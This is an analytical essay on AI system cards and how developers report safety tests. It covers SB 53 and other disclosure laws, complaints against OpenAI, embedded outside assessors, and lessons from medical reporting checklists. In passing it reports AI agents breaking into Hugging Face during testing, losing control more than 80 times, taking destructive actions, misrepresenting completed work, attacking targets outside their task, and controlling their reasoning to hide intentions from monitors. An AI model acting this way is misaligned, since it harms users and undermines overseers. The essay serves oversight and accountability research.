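A developer's stated reason for dropping a test still needs checking against earlier scores. OpenAI said it retired the two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. This is clearly true of Connectors, on which the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.999 or 1.000. On the other test, Search and Function-Calling, they scored between 0.897 and 0.946, which leaves room for improvement. Astra may have scored close to 1 on that test, but OpenAI didn't publish the score.

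The two probable replacements are harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't describe them as replacements. In the July test of data destruction, the model had to complete tasks without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 0.83, a little worse than GPT-5.5 at 0.88. In the new workplace tests, Sol took destructive actions 2.9% of the time and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the tasks are different, so readers can't tell whether Astra has fixed the weakness that the July test found. (A version of the old test also survives in the section on monitoring, where OpenAI measures whether a second model would notice the destruction, not how often it happens.)

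The forecasts missing from the Astra card matter more. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had Sol write new replies to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, then counted the bad ones. It predicted, for example, that sexual content violating its rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI could not compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the results after release because its method had changed, but it promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards. The corresponding sections of the Astra card contain neither new ChatGPT forecasts nor a check of the old ones. OpenAI kept only the forecast for its own employees' coding work, which it describes as a poor direct measure of safety in public use.

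There may be a good reason for this, such as a lack of time between the releases. A grader should search the rest of the card and its appendices, then ask OpenAI, before calling the forecasts missing. The label "unexplained" shouldn't count as evidence of concealment.

Comparing titles alone would miss some changes. Both cards include a test of how well the model can control its written reasoning. A model that can do this may be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. In July, OpenAI reported results on five sets of questions. For Astra it reported three, and explained that they were closely correlated with the full set. OpenAI introduced its tests of how the model treats users under 18 in an August update to GPT-5.6, so they would look new in the Astra card to a reader who compared only the two cards.

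### Registering tests before running them

If developers registered their tests in advance, graders could compare the system card with the plan. STREAM already includes a question about whether the developer registered what evidence would change its conclusion. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have drafted a fuller protocol called PREP-eval, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists as forthcoming.

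*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before deciding whether to release a model: the types of harm they will test for, how rare a failure the test should be able to detect, how they will choose the test cases, and what results would change the decision. The second point prevents a common mistake. If a model fails at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 attempts, this is

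$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so a clean result from 300 attempts is reasonable evidence against a failure rate above 1%, but says little about a rate of one in a thousand. A developer that had registered the smaller figure as its target could not later present 300 clean attempts as success.

Developers can reasonably object that their tests change while a model is in development. OpenAI built the honeypot test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so it could not have registered the test much earlier. It created two other alignment tests after Astra had finished training, which is an advantage because the model can't have trained on them. It also repeatedly revised a test involving a message board for AI agents to make it better at provoking bad behaviour. A rule that froze every test at the start of development would have prevented these additions and revisions.

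Medicine allows changes but requires authors to declare them. A developer could likewise keep a dated log of each test it adds, revises or drops, with the reason. It could also experiment freely first and register only the final version, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) demonstrates. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, with a rule for choosing which future models to test. Six eligible models came out afterwards. The researchers treated the test on the first as confirmatory and the rest as exploratory.

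Registering tests in advance works well for outsiders, who can't have tested a model that doesn't exist yet. But a developer can privately test an unfinished version of its model and register only the tests it expects the model to pass. To prevent this, the developer would have to register its tests before the main training run, or give an independent body access to its internal test logs. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test or help an attacker, so the developer might give the full plan to the independent body and publish only a summary.

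Registration would also have the two weaknesses it has in medicine. A developer could leave a test out of the registry, as apparently happened with the five vilazodone trials, and someone would still have to spend hours comparing each card with its plan.

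## What a legal duty to disclose changes

A checklist isn't legally binding by itself, but a government can fine a company for leaving out information the law requires. A 2007 US law requires researchers to post the results of most clinical trials online, but a count published in 2020 found that no results had been posted for more than a third of the trials due to report. California has had a disclosure law for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest models, since January 2026. The law leaves most of the detail to the developers, so the first disputes have been about what OpenAI promised in its own documents.

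### Trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov

A registered plan shows what researchers intended to measure but not what they found. The US Congress tried to close this gap with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, and a rule that took effect in January 2017 set out the details. For most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage, the sponsor or lead researcher must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The registry has fixed fields for the number of participants, the result for each outcome and the harms. The duty applies whether or not a journal publishes the trial.

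DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new rule and found that only 41% had done so on time. Late reports brought the total to 64%, according to InSight+, an Australian medical news site, leaving about 1,500 trials with no reported results. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The same team had earlier found a similar failure to report in Europe, where the law also required it.

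DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving" and thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason. The FDA can seek fines of $10,000 or more for each day a violation continues, but it had never fined anyone when the study came out. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

The study can't show how many results researchers would have posted without the law, so 64% may still be a large improvement. It also measured only whether results were posted, not whether they were complete. But the law did make missing results easy to count, because every trial has a due date and a public page. DeVito and colleagues used these to build a website that tracks each sponsor's compliance.

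### What California requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

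A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The framework has to address ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each topic. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

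When it releases a new or substantially modified model, a developer also has to publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise four other things:

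- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to follow the framework.

A grader could check the seven facts in a couple of minutes. The summaries are harder to check because SB 53 doesn't define how much detail they need. Suppose a developer wrote: "We tested the model for biological and hacking risks. It stayed below our thresholds. One outside group took part, and we applied our usual safeguards." This summary would meet almost none of STREAM's 28 criteria, but it might well satisfy the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish far more, so the Act matters most for companies that would otherwise publish very little.

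The Act standardizes only the topics. It encourages developers to match the industry's best practices in their transparency reports but does not require them to. The legislature seems to have wanted more consistency than this, since it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the Act's findings. Brookings, a research institute, describes the frameworks as standardized, but a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis was more accurate in calling the bill "a very light-touch approach".

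Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is weaker than STREAM's rule, which also requires an attestation. A developer that only has to publish a summary can usually leave out a sensitive detail without redacting anything.

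SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban may be more useful than the list of contents when a developer leaves out tests. If a developer published four reassuring results and hid a fifth that contradicted them, the state could argue that the card was misleading even though each sentence in it was true. It is hard to predict how a court would rule.

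Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will publish only anonymized totals for the incidents.

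The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers.

The Act also doesn't provide for routine checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower provisions do help with the hardest kind of omission. A developer can't punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the Act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. These employees might know about a test that the developer left out of the system card.

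### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The table compares SB 53 with the two state laws that followed it and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Law or code | Public | For the regulator only | Required contents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Ten framework topics, seven basic facts and four summaries | In force since January 2026 |
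| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports | Close to California's, but a state office can write rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit report | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | California's list, with the four summaries in machine-readable form | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
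| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model report | Detailed account of each relevant evaluation | In use since August 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it much closer to California's SB 53. According to a summary by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the transparency report must contain the same basic facts as California's. An important difference is that a new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).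 Earlier drafts of California's law let the Attorney General set some definitions by rule, but the legislature removed this power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Illinois went further by requiring audits. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the state as the third to regulate large AI developers and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result.

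The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, although the developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and explains how it reached its conclusions. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Of the laws in the table, this Act comes closest to STREAM's attestation.

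An audit can't make up for weak reporting requirements, though. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, so a developer with a modest framework and a short, accurate summary could pass. But the ban on misleading statements is in the same part of the Act as the audit, so an auditor arguably has to check whether the developer hid an unwelcome result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

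The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Both states also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so the duty presumably begins with the Act in January 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028, though most will already have one for California.

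Developers that sign the EU Code agree to report much more detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. In their model reports, signatories describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they got the model to perform at its best and, where applicable, how its scores compare with people's. They also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Reed and colleagues found that system cards in 2025 lacked several of these details, including sample questions.

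The developer sends the full model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information from it. A detailed checklist for AI evaluations therefore already has some legal weight, but outsiders can't use it to grade the reports. If a system card doesn't mention the human comparison, readers can't tell whether the AI Office has received one.

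### Two complaints against OpenAI

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

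The framework called for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It also acknowledged having no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relying on proxies.

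Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Without a ruling, it is unclear whether a developer can use the disputed model's own system card to settle what its framework means. If it can, the legal duty to follow a framework is much weaker than it looks. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used inside the company.

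The second complaint concerned missing information. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four types of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give each risk a tier from one to three. In September, the Midas Project pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained none of these tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

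OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and said the newer document sets out how its practices match particular legal requirements. The company had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for hacking.

This defence is reasonable for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, because the cards cover both subjects. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. The Astra card contains relevant evidence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task, but not the overall judgement that OpenAI promised to make. If OpenAI assigned a tier and kept it private, it seems to have left a result out of its transparency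 report. If it never assigned one, it seems not to have followed its framework. A court might accept that the Preparedness assessments served the same purpose, but OpenAI would have to explain how they did so for loss of control.

The second complaint is also easier to check than the first. OpenAI had promised something specific, so outsiders could search three system cards for four tiers. To judge the first complaint, they had to interpret the framework and estimate the model's autonomy.

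### What California has done since

California's main action against OpenAI has been about a different matter, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state's investigation led to a subpoena at the end of September, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November.

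The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Neither of the Midas Project's complaints appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

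The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can still count if it causes catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. Many of these incidents may therefore not have been reportable. The transparency report wouldn't necessarily have revealed them either, because a developer publishes it only when it makes a model available to others, and these agents were still in testing.

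### Should the law fix the items?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, sets out the case for leaving developers some freedom. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad practice, but waiting could leave the public exposed. Developers also have much of the technical expertise. Under the law, developers therefore design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the government checks their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

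Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California has to make early, because these choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years. (As they disclosed, one of the writers now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services and one of the advisers at OpenAI.)

Legislatures have good practical reasons to be cautious about fixed items. A legislature that had listed the important tests in 2025 would probably have left out the ones OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Publishing details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Developers may also write just enough to satisfy each item, as authors did with the ARRIVE form at *PLOS ONE*.

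But leaving the contents to developers gives them an incentive to be vague. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking a promise in its framework but not for making a vague one. OpenAI would have been harder to criticise in September if it had never mentioned risk tiers. It could still remove them from the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise other developers to promise less, and their system cards would then have fewer unlawful omissions but no more information.

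Fixed items would also be fairer to developers. Hochul complained that under the first version of the RAISE Act, companies would face broad duties without knowing exactly what they were. It is easier for a company to prove that it stated the number of questions in a test than to prove that a summary is detailed enough.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the law sets how developers report a test but not which tests they run. CONSORT takes this approach to trials and doesn't tell researchers which drug to study or how many patients to enrol. A similar rule for system cards could require developers to report the number of questions, the human comparison, the model version and safeguards, and the terms on which outside evaluators worked. Developers could still invent new tests. They could give sensitive details to a regulator or auditor, as the EU Code and the Illinois law already allow,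 and say publicly that they had done so.

Someone would have to keep the list current. In California, that would probably take a new law, because the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of the models and developers subject to the law. New York's new office may be able to add items by rule, depending on how broadly it interprets its powers. It would also need staff to compare the cards with the list. Even though the items on ClinicalTrials.gov are about as clear as a legislature could make them, sponsors left about 1,500 trials unreported when nobody fined them.

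## Which biomedical findings carry over to system cards

A finding from medical journals applies to system cards only if the same cause affects them too. Unverified forms and overlooked omissions will probably affect both, because people fill in forms and read long documents in much the same way. The slow improvement in medicine is a poor guide to how quickly system cards will improve, because it came from thousands of authors and only a handful of companies publish system cards. Those companies also have a say in what outside assessors publish, and none of the assessments announced so far appears to include a check that the card is complete.

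### Five findings and their causes

| Finding in medicine | Likely cause | Does the cause exist for system cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a checklist leaves most gaps | Nobody compares the paper with the checklist | Yes |
| Asking for a completed checklist improves a few easy items | Authors can look up a fact and add a sentence | Yes, for facts the developer has on file |
| Authors report items that need judgement worst | Authors misunderstand the item or never took the precaution | Partly, but secrecy is another cause |
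| Reviewers overlook omissions | Nothing on the page draws attention to them | Yes |
| Average compliance rises slowly over decades | Many authors and journals change their habits separately | No |

Endorsing a checklist takes a journal almost no effort, and a developer could endorse STREAM just as easily. Developers' existing promises suggest that endorsement might change little. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which commits it to very little. It made a much firmer promise about risk tiers, but the Midas Project could not find the tiers in three cards.

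Requesting a completed checklist would probably improve reporting of the exact model version, the number of questions and the number of runs. The testing team has these on file, just as authors in IICARus could look up the cage temperature. A human comparison is harder to add. If nobody recruited virologists for the test, the team can't get their scores by filling in a form a week before release.

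Even in medicine, the evidence on items that need judgement is less clear. He et al. found that trial reports omitted the dates of recruitment almost as often as allocation concealment, though copying a date takes no judgement. The 2025 system cards lacked the evidence that would have changed a conclusion, which takes judgement to report, but they also lacked sample questions and full details of elicitation, which developers may have withheld on purpose. A grader therefore can't assume that the worst-reported items are the ones developers found hardest to understand.

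The finding that reviewers tend to miss omissions should apply almost unchanged to system cards, because it stems from how people read, whatever the subject. Omissions are probably even harder to notice in a 200-page card. However, the same developer publishes a new card every few months, so readers can compare it with the previous one. Most trials have no earlier edition to compare.

The slow rise in compliance is the biomedical finding least likely to apply to system cards, where sudden changes in either direction are more likely. Trial reports improved over about half a century, but a developer can change all its future cards in an afternoon by editing a template. The cards can get worse just as quickly. Simula found that Anthropic had dropped certain details about contamination from one card to the next.

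### The company as author and editor

Drug companies, like AI developers, report on their own products, and they posted their results on ClinicalTrials.gov more reliably than universities did. But a company that wants a drug approved must also show the FDA its unfavorable results, and no US law requires AI developers to give a regulator a comparable file on every model.

A recent example shows what such a file can add. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated that one of the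 company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A grader using a checklist would have given Anthropic credit for stating a clear conclusion, but only someone with the private version of the report could see how much doubt the public version left out.

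The largest improvements in medicine came at journals where editors pressed authors to fix their papers. Nobody outside an AI company can refuse its system card the way an editor can refuse a paper. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's governance, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data caused other delays. A body with that power could insist on a complete card. As far as is known, though, the committee has used it only on models, not on documents, and the campaign notes that the public doesn't know when or why.

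Outside criticism can lead to changes after publication. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote the later one to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This resembles a journal's request for revisions, except that Anthropic had already published the report and could have ignored the criticism.

### A small, fast-moving field

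Readers can learn little about a single system card from an average over thousands of papers. Even an average over system cards can mislead. If five developers each give human comparisons for 80% of their tests and one then stops giving them, the average falls to 64%, although four developers are still at 80% and the fifth is at zero. A developer's previous card is a much better basis for predicting its next one.

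The CONSORT group revised its checklist after five years, then nine, then fifteen. Checklists for AI testing will need revising sooner. McCaslin and colleagues call theirs "version 1" because they expect to update it, and warn that not every lesson from older fields will apply to AI. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, a gap that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, said would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that assessors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds, which may happen within days or weeks.

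Checklist items go out of date more slowly than the tests. "How many questions were there?" was worth asking in 2023 and still is. The bigger problem is that a checklist may cover the wrong part of development. STREAM's first version is for chemical and biological benchmarks, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier. A developer could fully describe every test of the final model without telling readers about that kind of danger.

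Medical researchers know why allocation concealment matters, so they know why trial reports should describe it. It is not always clear what a good alignment test looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. Someone writing a checklist for such tests has to guess which details will matter. That is a reason to keep the list provisional, but also to ask for more detail, since outsiders need to see the methods to improve them.

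### When a developer has good reason to leave something out

Trial authors rarely need to keep their methods secret for public safety. Developers sometimes do. ISED Canada recommends disclosing as much as possible but accepts three reasons for holding part of a test back:

- the questions contain dangerous information, for example about making weapons
- the results would teach attackers how to get around a model's safeguards
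- published questions could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

Evaluators can usually publish something in place of the missing material. They can explain how they wrote and checked the questions, make up a harmless example or describe the attacks in general terms. ISED Canada suggests keeping a large part of a test private to protect it from contamination. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

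Commercial secrecy is a more awkward reason for omitting information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing power and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with the companies' past dealings said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

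Safety and commercial reasons for withholding information can overlap heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might call that a safety reason, but a company worried about its competitors would want the same redactions, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

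A grader could mark such items as "withheld" and count them separately, provided the developer says what kind of detail is missing, why, and who outside the company has seen it. As under STREAM, a withheld item shouldn't count as reported unless there is an attestation. Neither danger nor secrecy excuses most of the simpler gaps in the 2025 cards. For example, publishing a confidence interval wouldn't help a terrorist and would be of little use to a competitor.

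### Outside assessors in place of peer reviewers

System cards do not go through journal peer review. The closest substitute is a new arrangement that places outside assessors inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that the assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. By October, Reuters had reported that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish.

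Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and have about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into them. METR can tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

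OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists what each group will examine and what control OpenAI has over what that group publishes. It also includes METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, including its Risk Reports | Require redactions in agreed categories, but not veto findings |
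| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Request redactions and delays, but not redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Read the report first, request redactions and delays, and bar results on models used only inside the company |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Request redactions and delays |
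| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Request redactions and delays |

Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes these terms. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", a word STREAM uses for confirmation by an independent party. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

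Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is a good example of disclosing the terms of an assessment. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people with influence over releases will see what is withheld from the public.

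OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's work is even less like peer review because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

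None of these assignments, as announced, includes comparing a system card with a checklist or with the full list of tests the company ran. METR's catalogue of its work up to November 2026 contains reviews of risk reports, evaluations of models and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, but no title suggests a check of a card for completeness. In earlier outside testing, OpenAI asked each team to apply its own methods to a particular capability or risk, which gave the team no reason to audit the rest of the card.

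METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a completeness check of a system card. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and judged, among other things, whether the information was adequate. It found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A completeness check needs this kind of access, but METR used it to review risk reports, not a system card.

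The check would be easy to add. An assessor already inside the company could ask for a list of every safety test run on a model, compare it with the card and publish how many tests the company ran and how many it reported. This would not expose dangerous details or training methods. Transluce is well placed to try this for alignment tests, but OpenAI is showing it only some of them, and six weeks is a short time.

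Developers can tell readers whether redacted information matters to a report's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. A developer could put a similar sentence in its system card, and an assessor could confirm it.

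### Why a checklist might work better here than in medicine

The small number of developers is also a reason for optimism. In the *BMJ Open* trial, specific requests from someone who had checked the paper clearly improved reporting, but checking eight items took 87 minutes. At that rate, checking the 44,000 papers submitted to *PLOS ONE* in a year would take

$$44{,}000 \times \frac{87}{60} \approx 64{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

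which is more than 30 full-time jobs. Making 200 judgements about a system card would take about 36 hours at the same speed. Even with 30 cards a year, one person could do it all in roughly 1,100 hours. The most effective method in medicine was too expensive for most journals, but it is easily affordable for system cards.

With so few developers, a review can name each one's gaps. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores OpenAI 0 on a question about its main public datasets, with the note "Not disclosed", and 1 on a question about its web crawler. Few trial authors have their omissions listed publicly like this. A developer also writes another card within months, so it can fill the gap there and keep the new paragraph in its template.

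This is a good argument for details that are harmless and easy to find, but it's less convincing for the rest. The public tends to notice alarming results, and a missing description of the graders seldom makes the news. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these documents on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams under intense time pressure. A company may also decide that a day of bad publicity would do it less harm than revealing its elicitation methods to a competitor. And outsiders can't use a checklist to shame a company over a test they don't know about.

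Testing the two views is difficult with so few developers. Suppose six developers agreed to a trial, and three of them, chosen at random, received a checklist. Even if all three then reported more than all of the others, this would happen by luck one time in

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

so the best possible result would still be fairly weak evidence.

Randomising the criteria would be better. For each developer, a grader could pick half of the applicable STREAM criteria at random and send specific requests about only those. With about 20 criteria each, six developers would provide around 120 comparisons, although the answers from one company would not be independent. The requests might also make a developer more careful and so improve its reporting on the other half, in which case the trial would understate their benefit.

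If requests affect system cards as they do medical papers, they should improve the reporting of facts such as the number of questions, but do little to improve the reporting of elicitation or of evidence that would change a conclusion. If the optimists are right, reporting on the harder criteria should improve too, and later cards should keep the improvements without another request. To measure the effect of publicity, the grader could publish a random half of the remaining omissions, withhold the rest until the next card, and compare how many from each half the developer fixes.

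An easier first step would be to score the 2026 cards of the three developers that Reed and colleagues studied, using the same rules and ideally graders who don't know which year each passage comes from. This wouldn't prove that the checklist caused any change, but a large improvement on the hardest criteria within 18 months would be unlike anything in the medical literature on reporting checklists.
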